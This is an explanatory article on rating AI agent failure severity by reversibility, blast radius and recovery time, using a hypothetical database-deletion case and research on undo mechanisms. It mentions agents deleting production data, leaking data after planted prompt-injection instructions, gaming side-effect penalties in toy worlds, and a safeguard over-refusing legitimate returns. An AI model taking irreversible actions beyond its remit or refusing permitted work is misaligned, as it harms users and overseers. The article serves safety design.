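# Reversibility, blast radius and recovery time as dimensions of AI agent failure severity

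## What makes one agent error worse than another

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software, for example by editing files, changing databases, sending messages or moving money. The severity of an agent's error is how bad its consequences are. Part of it is the immediate loss, meaning the damage visible at the moment of the error, before any repair or spread. The rest depends on whether anyone can undo the effect (reversibility), how many systems and people it reaches (blast radius) and how long it takes to put things right (recovery time). Engineers who run large computer services used all three ideas before agents existed. Governments, AI companies and researchers now apply them to agents, though not always with the same names or definitions.

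### Agents, tools and live systems

There is no single agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude models, defines one as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition that bears directly on severity, namely that an agent pursues a goal over many steps and people check it far less often than it acts.

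A tool call is one action that an agent takes through software, such as running a command or sending an email. Many tool calls change nothing. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, separates tools that only read or analyse data from action tools, which directly modify something outside the agent, such as a file, an account balance or a drone's course. An agent without action tools can still mislead its user, but it cannot act on its own mistake. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly separates the agent's context, which is the information it has gathered so far, from whatever it has changed in the outside world. An operator can always roll back the context by truncating it, but changes to the outside world can be rolled back only partly, depending on the action.

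A production system is the live system that customers use, rather than a copy developers use for testing. A backup is a saved copy of a system's data from an earlier time. Restoring the last usable backup does not bring back newer work, which falls into the data-loss window.

### Four cases

A hypothetical company runs booking software for 200 rental firms and asks an agent to clear out old test records. In three of four versions of this example, the agent mistakenly runs a deletion command against the production system and erases the bookings of all 200 firms. In the fourth, it deletes nothing but sends the list of bookings to the wrong address.

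| Case | The error | The repair | Recovery time | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent deletes the bookings | An engineer undoes the deletion | 5 minutes | Nothing |
| B | The agent deletes the bookings | An engineer restores a backup that is 6 hours old | 4 hours | Bookings from the last 6 hours, unless someone re-enters them |
| C | The agent deletes the bookings | The backup is gone too, so staff rebuild the records by hand | 10 days | Some records, for good |
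| D | The agent emails the booking list to a stranger | None that reaches the stranger's knowledge | No end point | The confidentiality of the list |

Cases A to C begin with the same command and the same immediate loss of 200 calendars. They differ in what the company had arranged beforehand. In case A, the database keeps deleted records for a while. In case B, the company has a backup in a separate place. In case C, the backup was on the same storage as the live data, so the command removed both, and the company learns this only when an engineer looks for the backup.

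Reversibility therefore depends on both the action and the means available to undo it. An action can be reversed by restoration, which returns the affected thing to its earlier state, or by compensation, which makes up for an effect without erasing it, as a refund does. Irreversible harm is the part that neither removes. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full; the party that acted must already be able to write that state back without another person's help; and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If the company counts as the party that acted, case A meets all three, provided that no customer turned up during those five minutes. Case B fails the first condition because the record is missing six hours of bookings, and case C fails it because there is hardly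 any record. Case D fails only the third condition, which is enough to rule out exact restoration. The company still holds every booking, but backups cannot change what the stranger has read.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that designers describe undo by the consequences it reverses rather than the commands it reverses. Reverting a local file does not retract a software release that has already gone out, and cancelling a tool call does not delete data the call has already copied.

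Not everyone ties reversibility to circumstances in this way. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a 2025 report from a non-profit that convenes AI companies and researchers, gives "deletes or overwrites data" as an example of an irreversible action, without mentioning backups. This is a defensible rule of thumb for deciding which agents to watch most closely, because whoever is deciding may not know whether the backups work. But it would put cases A and C in the same category if used to describe what happened. European law takes circumstances into account up to a point. When the European Commission considers which uses of AI belong on the high-risk list of the EU's AI Act, one criterion is how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome, given the technical solutions available. Under the same clause, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya,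 outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so case D would probably fall under that exception if the list in that case names private customers.

Blast radius is the set of systems, records or people that an error affects. In cases A to C, it includes 200 firms and whichever of their customers notice the gap. In case D, it includes everyone on the list, even people who will never hear about the error. Recovery time runs from the error itself, not from its discovery, until the affected people have what they had before or an equivalent that they accept. In case B, the firms can work again after 4 hours, but a booking inside the six-hour window is not recovered until somebody re-enters it, perhaps from a confirmation email. If no such trace exists, the booking is never recovered.

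Sources disagree about whether reversibility is part of severity. Waghmare and Sufi separate the two because an action that someone can later compensate for may still do serious harm, or waste people's time, before the compensation arrives. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, treats reversibility as part of severity and lists the number of people affected as a separate consideration. The definitions used here also treat reversibility as part of severity. The choice of label matters little as long as nobody infers from "reversible" that an error was mild. An agent that cuts off a hospital's phone line for ten minutes has done something fully reversible, but someone may have needed an ambulance during that time.

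### Severity, probability and what might have happened

The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, as quoted in IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024). IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for the digital sector, applies the same split to agents. It lists the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions, among other things, under impact, and the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task under likelihood. Access to external systems appears on both lists, which makes sense because an agent with that access can do damage in those systems and also encounters more text that attackers have written to mislead it.

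Severity is easy to confuse with likelihood. Syed and colleagues rate the severity of a dozen kinds of agent failure by the scope of the harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy at the point of failure and the chance of detecting the problem before harm occurs. They present the ratings as illustrative judgements without empirical validation. Autonomy, however, mostly affects how likely a mistake is to go through unchecked. If the booking company's agent runs the wrong command once in ten thousand jobs instead of once in a hundred, case C becomes rarer but no less severe. The remedies for likelihood and severity differ too. Requiring a person to approve every deletion makes the error less likely but does nothing for the 200 firms if that person approves the wrong one. Moving the backup to separate storage turns case C into case B without changing how likely the error is.

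An assessment of severity should also separate potential consequences from actual ones. The agent in the example had permission to delete all 200 firms' bookings. If it had deleted only one firm's, its actual reach would have been one firm and its potential reach 200. Stein calls the set of things an agent's tools allow it to do its action space, and says that a large action space is not itself a harm but makes more harms possible. Someone deciding what permissions to grant can consider only potential consequences. An incident report should include both kinds, because a report on case A that records only five minutes of trouble leaves out how close the company came to case C.

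Figures on agents' actions usually describe potential rather than actual harm. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. These actions would be hard to take back if they were wrong, but most of them may have been right. Claude rated each call separately, and Anthropic could not tell whether some of the actions were simulations. The sample also over-represents long programming sessions with many small file edits, which makes the share lower than it would be in a count by deployment.

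### How the dimensions act on each other

Detection time links the three dimensions. Suppose nobody notices the empty calendars in case A for a week. Undo functions keep deleted data for a limited period, and after that the company has to restore from its backups, as in case B but with a longer delay. Companies also overwrite old backups with new ones. If the backups from before the deletion are gone by the time somebody looks, the newer ones contain an empty database, and the company is in case C even though the agent made no further error.

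Undoing an agent's error late can destroy work done since the error. If firms keep taking bookings in a system that an agent has emptied by mistake, a rollback to a saved earlier version erases the new bookings along with the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi produced this effect in small trials with files and databases, where the restored data matched the original but a later writer's work was lost.

An unnoticed error can spread into other systems. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps in the supply chain to order far too much or too little stock. In the booking example, an accounting program that reads from the same database might refund customers whose bookings no longer exist, and each refund would then have to be corrected separately. IMDA also notes that a change becomes harder to reverse once it triggers an obligation such as a contract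 or a sale. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes the same process within a single agent's work, where an assumption left unchecked at step two affects the steps after it, and an early irreversible action limits which corrections remain possible. Partnership on AI therefore emphasizes early detection, which stops a failure before it cascades. Detection can be slow, however. An internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it (Srikumar and Nguyen, *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, 2026).

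Wider reach lengthens repair. In case C the staff take 10 days to rebuild the records of 200 firms, or 20 firms a day. At that pace, two firms would take less than an hour of an eight-hour day, though real repairs also include work that doesn't depend on the number of firms, such as finding out what went wrong. Longer repairs also widen reach. A ten-day repair affects every customer whose rental starts within those ten days, while a five-minute repair affects almost none of them. Some of those customers will rent elsewhere, and the firm can refund them but cannot restore the holiday they had planned.

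### Why agents sharpen the problem

Most of this also applies to a careless employee with database access. One difference is that an agent turns a language model's ordinary mistakes into actions. Partnership on AI compares a chatbot that lists the wrong restaurants with an agent that books the wrong one. The chatbot's user can ignore the mistake, while the agent's user has to cancel a reservation. Syed and colleagues add that an agent may repeat or compound its error before a person notices. IMDA warns that agents work so fast that it is difficult for an overseer to step in before harm occurs. Asking people to approve every action leads them to approve without looking.

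Agents increasingly have the permissions that make such errors severe. Stein tracked tools that developers publish through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software, and found that action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. He estimates use from downloads and cannot see whether agents called the tools, so the trend is better evidence of what agents can do than of what they did.

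Step-by-step review is common but not universal. In Anthropic's data, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and the share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. New users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets these trends as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in. That interpretation is plausible, and the newer style may do little harm in programming, where a developer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. But it protects people only where the agent's actions are reversible, and in case D the interruption comes after the email has been sent.

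## Classifying actions by what it takes to undo them

Anyone who sets an agent's permissions has to judge in advance which of its mistakes people could undo. Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, from R0 for calls with no effect to R4 for irreversible ones. The class describes what a call does when it succeeds as requested and leaves out tool malfunctions. The scheme still covers many agent errors, because they are successful calls aimed at the wrong target, as in cases A to C, where the deletion command worked correctly.

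The examples below come from the authors' registry, a list of real tools with a class for each.

| Class | What undoing the call takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Displaying the edits a programmer is about to save | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The acting party writes back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen changed | Saving a new version to a project's history | Act, then notify |
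| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No action recalls or compensates for the effect | Running a command that overwrites database records | Never act alone |

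R1 requires all three conditions for exact restoration, while R2 allows a small difference. For example, deleting a newly created table undoes its creation almost entirely, but in the database program SQLite, a table that numbers its own rows leaves an empty bookkeeping table behind. A refund belongs in R2 only if its cost has a known limit and the acting party accepts the result. The customer does not have to accept it, so a company could classify an action as R2 while the people it harmed still think they have lost money.

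R3 covers effects that only a person or an outside process can repair, but also any change to access, credentials, availability or physical state, however easy the repair. The ten-minute cut to a hospital's phone line would be R3 even though the line comes back intact. R3 is therefore partly a judgement about how much harm an action may do before it is undone, which Waghmare and Sufi otherwise keep separate from reversibility.

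Deliberately sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. An automatic notification does not by itself make an action R4. If an agent moves a meeting and the calendar program emails the guests, the class depends on whether someone can move the meeting back. This convention keeps many ordinary actions out of R4, but it fits poorly with the condition that no outsider has seen the change. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every notification may assign a higher class than they did.

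### Why the tool's name is not enough

A tool call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, the details the agent fills in, such as which file to edit and how. The same file-editing tool can preview a change or make it, depending on the arguments. Waghmare and Sufi therefore give each tool the class of its broadest effect and lower it only when the arguments match a narrow form they have identified as safe. The absence of an obviously dangerous word is not enough, because a database command that begins with SELECT, the keyword for reading data, may still call a function that changes something. Calls that the classifier does not recognise are R4 by default.

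The software applied these rules as intended in all 738 checks. But the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks don't show whether the rules are right.

An action's class depends as much on how the tool is deployed as on the arguments it receives. Overwriting database records is R4 in the registry because the tool saves the change at once and keeps no copy of the old values. A company can lower that to R1 by copying the affected records before each call, provided it can write them back and the software confirms the copy first. If the copying fails, the call is R4 again. Copying a private file does not lower the class of a payment or access change that the same call triggers, and no copy lowers the class of a disclosure. Whether closing a browser tab can be undone also depends on details that the tool's name does not reveal. In the paper's tests, recovering an unsaved draft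 depended on the browser, how the page stored the text and how someone tried to reopen it.

An action's class can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Fetching a web page is normally harmless, but an agent that has just read private data could leak it in the address it requests. Once the agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's session guard assigns class R4 to any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied the guard to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained planted instructions from a simulated attacker. In 29 runs, the attack succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The guard would have paused that action in all 29, while a simpler rule that asks before every write would have paused it in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have requested approval 1,904 times, nine more than the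 simpler rule. However, all 11 additional catches depend on treating web reading as a possible leak, and Waghmare and Sufi excluded 18 other successful attacks because they could not tell which action was responsible.

### The registry and its weak validation

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Most of the tools only read data. Of the 203 that can change something, more than half are R4.

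| Class | Tools in the registry | Share | Tools the reviewer rated | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 34 | 30 |

These labels are drafts that the authors wrote with AI assistance, and only one person, Sufi himself, has reviewed a sample of them. He rated 148 tools, 139 of them by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. His ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. The authors do not treat the 51% match as an estimate of accuracy, because Sufi was not independent and not always right. One of the AI's suggestions, for example, overlooked an option that lets a supposedly read-only browser tool write a file.

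Most of the agreement was at the two ends of the scale, where 58 of 68 ratings matched, compared with 17 of 80 in the three middle classes. The reviewer kept only one of the 31 R1 tools in its class and moved the other 30 to classes in which the agent has to ask first. So the scheme separates reading from clearly irreversible action fairly well, but people applying it have not yet shown that they can agree on what is restorable, and letting an agent act alone depends on that judgement. The reviewer also moved 20 of the 33 R3 tools to R4. If his ratings held across the whole registry, about 31% of the tools would be R4 instead of 21.5%. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who can reverse it.

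### Hints that tools carry already

The Model Context Protocol has its own, simpler labels. A developer can mark a tool with four yes-or-no hints: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, and whether it reaches outside parties. By default, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, a tool without hints counts as one that writes, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outsiders. Hints are optional, and many servers ship without them. They can also be false. A malicious server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files, so the standard directs client software to distrust hints from unknown servers.

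The Model Context Protocol software reference contrasts destructive updates with purely additive ones, so an irreversible action can still count as non-destructive. The email in case D would count as additive because it overwrites nothing, and only the open-world hint would flag it.

Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their classes to see how far the two agree. Read-only tools became R0. Of the rest, tools that reach outsiders became R4, and tools confined to their own environment became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. Of the 536 tools, 481 had usable hints, and the translated class differed from the registry's for 118 of these, or 24.5%. The translated class was higher in 85 cases and lower in 33.

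Part of the difference is built in, because no combination of hints corresponds to compensation (R2). The hints therefore put all 13 comparable R2 tools in other classes, 11 in R4 and two in R1. An operator who relied on the hints would require permission for 41 tools that the registry would let run. More worrying, the hints would let the agent proceed with 20 tools for which the registry requires approval, 14 of them R4 in the registry. The registry's labels are themselves drafts, and nobody has established which label is right in each case of disagreement.

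The comparison used the November 2025 version of the standard. The list of changes for the July 2026 revision includes none to the four hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol's interest group for tool annotations has on its agenda the open question of whether hints should be able to change from one call to the next, which would let them reflect the arguments. The maintainers also accept that a hint on a single tool cannot capture risk that arises from a combination of tools. For example, a tool that searches emails is more dangerous in a session where the agent can also read web pages written by strangers and send messages out.

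### Reversibility as the chance of getting back

Both sets of labels depend on somebody's judgement about each tool. An older approach calculates reversibility from a model of the environment. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe the environment as a set of states and define how reachable state y is from state x:

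reach(x, y) = the highest average value of γ^N that any way of acting can achieve

N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor of at most 1. When γ is 1, the formula gives the highest possible chance of ever getting back. If the best available repair works four times in five and no second attempt is possible, reachability is 0.8. When γ is below 1, slow returns count for less. At 0.99, one of the values the researchers used, a guaranteed return in ten steps scores about 0.90, so the discounted version partly measures recovery time as well as reversibility.

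The simplest measure of irreversibility is 1 minus the reachability of the earlier state. Its flaw is that every permanent change gets the maximum score of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore look at all the states the agent's action has put out of reach, which they call relative reachability:

penalty = the average, over all states z, of max(reach(baseline, z) − reach(current, z), 0)

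The baseline is the state that would have existed without the agent's action.

Suppose a database has three records and no backup, and an agent can delete records but cannot recreate them. Each record is either present or gone, which makes eight possible states. Before the agent acts, it can reach all eight, since it could delete any combination of records. After it deletes record 1, it can reach only the four states without that record. Reachability has dropped from 1 to 0 for half of the states, so the penalty is 0.5.

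| Records deleted | States still within reach | Simple measure | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 of 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.875 |

If the agent could restore any record from a reliable backup, every entry in the last two columns would be 0 when γ is 1. The calculation accounts for the means of repair directly, whereas the R classes need a separate override.

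The worked case also shows a limitation of the measure. Each deleted record halves the number of remaining states, so deleting k records scores 1 − 1/2^k however large the database is. For the booking company, permanently losing 10 of its 200 calendars would already score 0.999, and losing all 200 would score barely more. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value. They also tested a related measure by Alexander Turner and colleagues, attainable utility, which compares how well the agent could still achieve a set of goals. With one goal per calendar ("keep this one"), suitably scaled, losing 10 calendars would score 0.05 and losing all 200 would score 1. These scores are closer to ordinary judgement, but they depend on somebody choosing sensible goals.

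The choice of baseline determines which changes count against the agent. If the present is compared with the moment the agent started, changes made by other people count too, so the agent has a reason to prevent them. In a toy sushi restaurant environment, agents penalized this way took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted removes that incentive but can create another. Agents rewarded for lifting a vase off a belt then put it back to break, as it would have without them. The researchers propose comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, while also following the action's delayed effects. The same reasoning applies after an incident. If a rental firm had cancelled a booking an hour before the agent deleted it, the cancellation is not part of the agent's harm.

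Krakovna and colleagues tested these measures and baselines on small grids of squares. In one, the agent had to push a box out of its way and could either push it into a corner, where it would be stuck, or take a slightly longer route that left it movable. Agents with the simple measure pushed the box into the corner under every baseline, while those with relative reachability or attainable utility took the longer route. The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which the researchers say is not feasible beyond such toy worlds. No company could list every possible state of its production system, so nobody could calculate these scores for a live database. For agents that use real software, the work's contribution is a precise idea of what an irreversible action takes away.

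### Searching for a way back before acting

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, need no list of states. They write down by hand which tools undo which others, and their software searches that list for a way back before it lets an agent proceed. They use five relations, which run roughly parallel to the R classes:

- Another tool exactly reverses the action.
- The same tool can reverse it while some condition holds, as when a customer changes the number of bags on a reservation.
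- Another action compensates at a named cost. Changing a flight back costs the difference in fare.
- The action uses up something irreplaceable, such as a single-use travel certificate.
- The effect leaves the system, as an email does.

When an agent proposes a change, the software starts from the current records and works backwards from the latest step, looking for an action that undoes each one. It scores the undo sequence by its weakest step, so a single irreversible step brings the score to zero, and it blocks the call if the score is below 0.80. No action in the airline example has an exact inverse. Cancelling a reservation and rebooking the same flight, for instance, produces a new reservation number.

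The share of airline decisions that count as reversible depends heavily on the cut-off score. In a log of 996 decisions for which the search had found a possible way to undo the action, every airline decision had one scoring at least 0.50, but only 36.6% had one scoring at least 0.80. All the retail decisions had one scoring at least 0.80. Whether a flight change counts as reversible therefore depends on how heavily the designers weigh a rebooking fee and where they set the cut-off.

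Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service conversations with six models in three domains (airline, retail and telecom). Average task reward, a measure of whether the agent did the job, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. In the airline domain, four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points, while the two strongest scored lower. The gains may have little to do with the search. When the researchers allowed only exact inverses, which the airline domain lacks, the software refused nearly every change, yet one model's reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The researchers did not run the undo sequences or record which refused calls would have caused harm.

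A system that forbids irreversible actions can block legitimate requests. In the retail tests, POLAR counted returning a delivered item as an effect that leaves the system and blocked it. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B model, average retail reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The researchers consider refusing such requests a plausible explanation for the drop, but they did not check the refusals one by one. They also built a version that asks the customer to confirm instead of refusing, but they have no reliable figures for it.

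### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's figure, 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls, is far below the 21.5% of tools in the registry that are R4. The two are compatible because the registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it, while Anthropic counted calls. Nearly half of those calls were for software engineering, where developers can usually restore a file.

Claude based its ratings on each call's instructions and conversation. Anthropic checked such ratings against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its staff from reading customers' data. Because Anthropic could not link calls into sessions, the ratings also miss context that Waghmare and Sufi found to matter. The 0.8% figure could be too high if some calls that look like final deletions have backups, or too low if some web requests that look harmless carry private data the agent read earlier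 in the session.

A small share per call can still add up over a long task. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one in 100 calls would be

1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 0.55

or about 55%. For 20 calls it would be about 15%, and for 500 about 98%.

However, the calls are probably not independent. An agent that cannot send messages, make payments or permanently delete data will take no irreversible actions in any number of calls, while one that answers customers' emails takes them all day. Suppose a tenth of sessions contain all the irreversible calls, so the rate is 8% in those sessions and zero elsewhere. If each session has 100 calls, nearly every session in that tenth would contain at least one irreversible call, but the share across all sessions would be about 10% instead of 55%. Both cases average 0.8 irreversible calls per session. With that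 average, the share of affected sessions could be anywhere from 0.8%, if a few sessions consisted entirely of irreversible calls, to 80%, if no session had more than one. Anthropic's data cannot narrow this range without a link between calls and sessions, so the 55% figure illustrates how quickly small rates accumulate but is a poor forecast for any particular agent. An operator can get a better estimate by counting the irreversible calls in its own agent's logs.

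A count of irreversible calls doesn't measure harm either, since many are trivial. Anthropic also had Claude rate the risk of each call from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). Calls that automatically sent meeting reminders averaged 1.7. The sender can't recall a reminder, but if it gives the wrong time, a second message can usually correct it.

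## Whether undo works: rollback, backups and compensation tested

A reversibility class is a prediction that some kind of undo will be available and work. It can be wrong if a saved copy is incomplete or somebody has changed the data since the error. The four main ways to undo a change are saved versions, backups, transactions and compensating actions.

### How each mechanism works

Git, the version-control program most software developers use, saves the state of a project's files at each commit. A rollback restores the files from an earlier commit. If an agent overwrites edits that a developer hasn't committed, Git can't restore them. Git doesn't store the company's database either, so rolling back a faulty program doesn't undo the program's changes to customers' records.

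Companies usually back up a whole database or disk on a schedule. To restore a backup, an engineer loads the copy onto working storage, checks that it is complete and connects the software to it. Many databases also keep a log of every change since the last backup. If the log is intact, an engineer can restore the backup, replay the changes and stop just before the agent's command, which cuts the data-loss window to almost nothing. The company in case B lost six hours of bookings because it had no such log.

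A transaction groups several changes so that they take effect together or not at all. Suppose the booking agent has to move a customer from one van to another. It opens a transaction, deletes the old booking and tries to create the new one. If the second van is taken, the database undoes the deletion and the customer keeps the original van. If both steps succeed, the agent commits the transaction, which makes the changes permanent.

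A rollback undoes database changes exactly and with little effort, but only before they are committed. Waghmare and Sufi ran the database tool that the registry puts in R4 because it saves each change immediately. When they sent a rollback command after a change, the database had no open transaction and the change stayed. An operator could hold a transaction open until a person has checked the result, but other users might then have to wait for the same records. A transaction also covers only the database it runs in, so an email that the agent sends halfway through stays sent even if the database discards its changes.

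Compensation is for jobs that cross several organisations' systems, where no single transaction can cover every step. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the standard pattern, the saga, in 1987. A saga splits a long job into small transactions that each commit separately, and pairs each one with an action that makes up for it. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the pattern to a trip with five bookings: a flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel has no rooms, the fourth step fails and the software cancels the earlier bookings in reverse order:

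T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1

T1 to T3 are the completed bookings, and C3 to C1 are their cancellations. The cancellations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

The traveller ends up with no trip and may still lose money. If the airline charges $150 to cancel, the Berlin hotel charges nothing and the $40 train ticket is non-refundable, the failure costs $190. It would have cost $150 if the software had booked the Cologne hotel before the train, so a designer can limit the damage by leaving the steps that are hardest to compensate until last. Compensation also can't help everyone the steps affected, such as another guest the Berlin hotel may have turned away while the agent held the room.

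### When a backup counts

In case C, the company had a backup and still lost records. A backup protects data from an agent only if it is stored separately from that data, recent, and known to restore correctly.

A backup is separate if the error that destroys the data cannot also destroy the backup. Keeping it in another building is not enough if the agent's credentials let it delete files in both places. A replica, a second live database that copies every change within seconds, protects against a broken machine but also copies a mistaken deletion. One practical check is to list everything the agent's credentials can change or delete, because any copy on that list is not protected from that agent.

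How much data a restore loses depends on the age of the copy and on how long the error goes unnoticed. With a backup every six hours and no log, restoring after a deletion that someone spots at once loses at most about six hours of work, or three on average if errors happen at random times. If nobody notices for two days, the engineer needs a copy from before the deletion. To keep the good bookings made since then, the engineer can load that copy beside the live system and move only the deleted bookings across. Somebody still has to decide what to do when a new booking and a recovered one conflict over the same van.

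Only a trial restoration shows whether a backup works. The backup program may have skipped a table, or staff may have lost the decryption key, and nobody finds out while the live system is running normally. A trial also shows how long restoration takes. Waghmare and Sufi apply similar reasoning to every kind of undo, arguing that the existence of an undo command does not justify letting an agent act alone. They add a verified recovery path and protection for later work to the three conditions for exact restoration.

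### Agent systems with an undo function

Public descriptions of agents seldom explain how to repair what an agent has done. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources. Of these, 40 clearly described the software through which agents call tools and 37 clearly described how it records their actions, but only two clearly described recovery. The researchers chose sources rich in technical detail, so the share may be lower elsewhere, but companies may also have recovery tools they do not write about.

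Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, describe one of the early designs built around undo. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand, and that an agent can therefore act first if its user can reverse the action or limit the damage. Their system, GoEx, offers two kinds of undo for databases and files. Versioning uses a database transaction or Git, which restores the earlier state dependably but is slower or takes more storage. Reversal uses a language model to write a second command that cancels the first. It lets other users carry on working but depends on the model getting the command right.

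GoEx tests a reversal before relying on it. For a database, the model writes a small imitation, and GoEx runs the action and its undo on it in an isolated environment. This uses far fewer resources than copying the real database. But the same model writes the undo and the imitation, so the undo could pass the test despite a misunderstanding that affects both. The imitation might also lack the real database's automatic rules, such as one that sends a refund whenever a booking is deleted.

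For actions on outside services, GoEx keeps a list of known reverse calls. If an action is not on the list, the model proposes a reverse call, and the software records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong once for each new kind of call. One such error is tolerable for a calendar entry but much less so for 200 firms' bookings. Developers can also fill in the list by hand and confine the agent to the actions it covers.

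When an action can't be undone, such as sending an email, GoEx limits which accounts the agent can use. It searches the user's request for the name of a service and releases only the matching credentials. A request to leave the bank alone would presumably still release the bank credentials, because it mentions the bank. GoEx has working software, but the paper reports no experiments, so it gives no figure for how often the model's undo commands work.

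Chang and Geng ran tests, but not of cancellations. Between 12 and 17 March 2025 they gave four scheduling puzzles to Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1, and compared the answers with what their own system, SagaLLM, is designed to do. In one puzzle, friends must run errands and collect each other from an airport before wedding photographs at 3:00 p.m. At 1:00 an accident triples travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan sent a driver to the airport just after 1:00, although he had arrived there by 12:40 under the earlier plan. Claude 3.7 acknowledged the accident but did not allow more time for the journey.

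These errors matter for undo because a program that compensates for completed steps needs an accurate record of which steps are complete. SagaLLM keeps that record outside the language model, in a log that later planning cannot rewrite. Chang and Geng write that only their system handled the accident correctly, but they also report that o1 produced a workable but cruder schedule. They report worked cases rather than success rates, and none of the puzzles required anyone to cancel a real booking. The evidence therefore supports keeping a separate record more than it supports the compensation mechanism.

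*SAFEFLOW* (2025) describes a similar record that marks each action as complete or incomplete. It also maps the dependencies between steps, so that when one fails, the software can roll back or replan only the steps that relied on it.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built undo into agents that repair faults in cloud services. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair and a fourth undoes the repair if it makes things worse. They score the severity of the system's condition as

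μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × lost capacity

where the weights w₁ to w₃ are positive numbers. Before a repair, the software records the current state. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. If μ is no higher afterwards, the software commits the repair, and if it is higher or the system has crashed, the undo agent reverses the commands one by one, starting with the latest. The software blocks commands that have no undo or replaces them with ones that do, for instance by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

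Chen and colleagues prove that, after each repair attempt, the system is never in a worse condition than when the fault was detected, because each attempt either leaves it no worse or ends in an undo. The proof assumes that the undo restores the earlier state exactly and that no other program is making changes at the same time. The researchers acknowledge that a perfect undo remains difficult in practice, particularly when an application keeps its own state or has interacted with outside systems.

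The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during a repair. In one worked example, the agent shuts down every running copy of a service, installs a faulty version and starts it again. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo returns it to 15. Customers are exposed to these intermediate states, although the other agents are not. A repair that quietly corrupts customers' records might not change μ, in which case the software would commit it.

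STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many simulated cloud faults as the best earlier agents on two test sets, with each language model tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3). Chen and colleagues credit its ability to undo a failed attempt and try another, so undo is useful for exploring repairs. This is the strongest performance result among these systems, but a success rate does not measure the harm done before a repair succeeds.

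### Why matching the starting state is not enough

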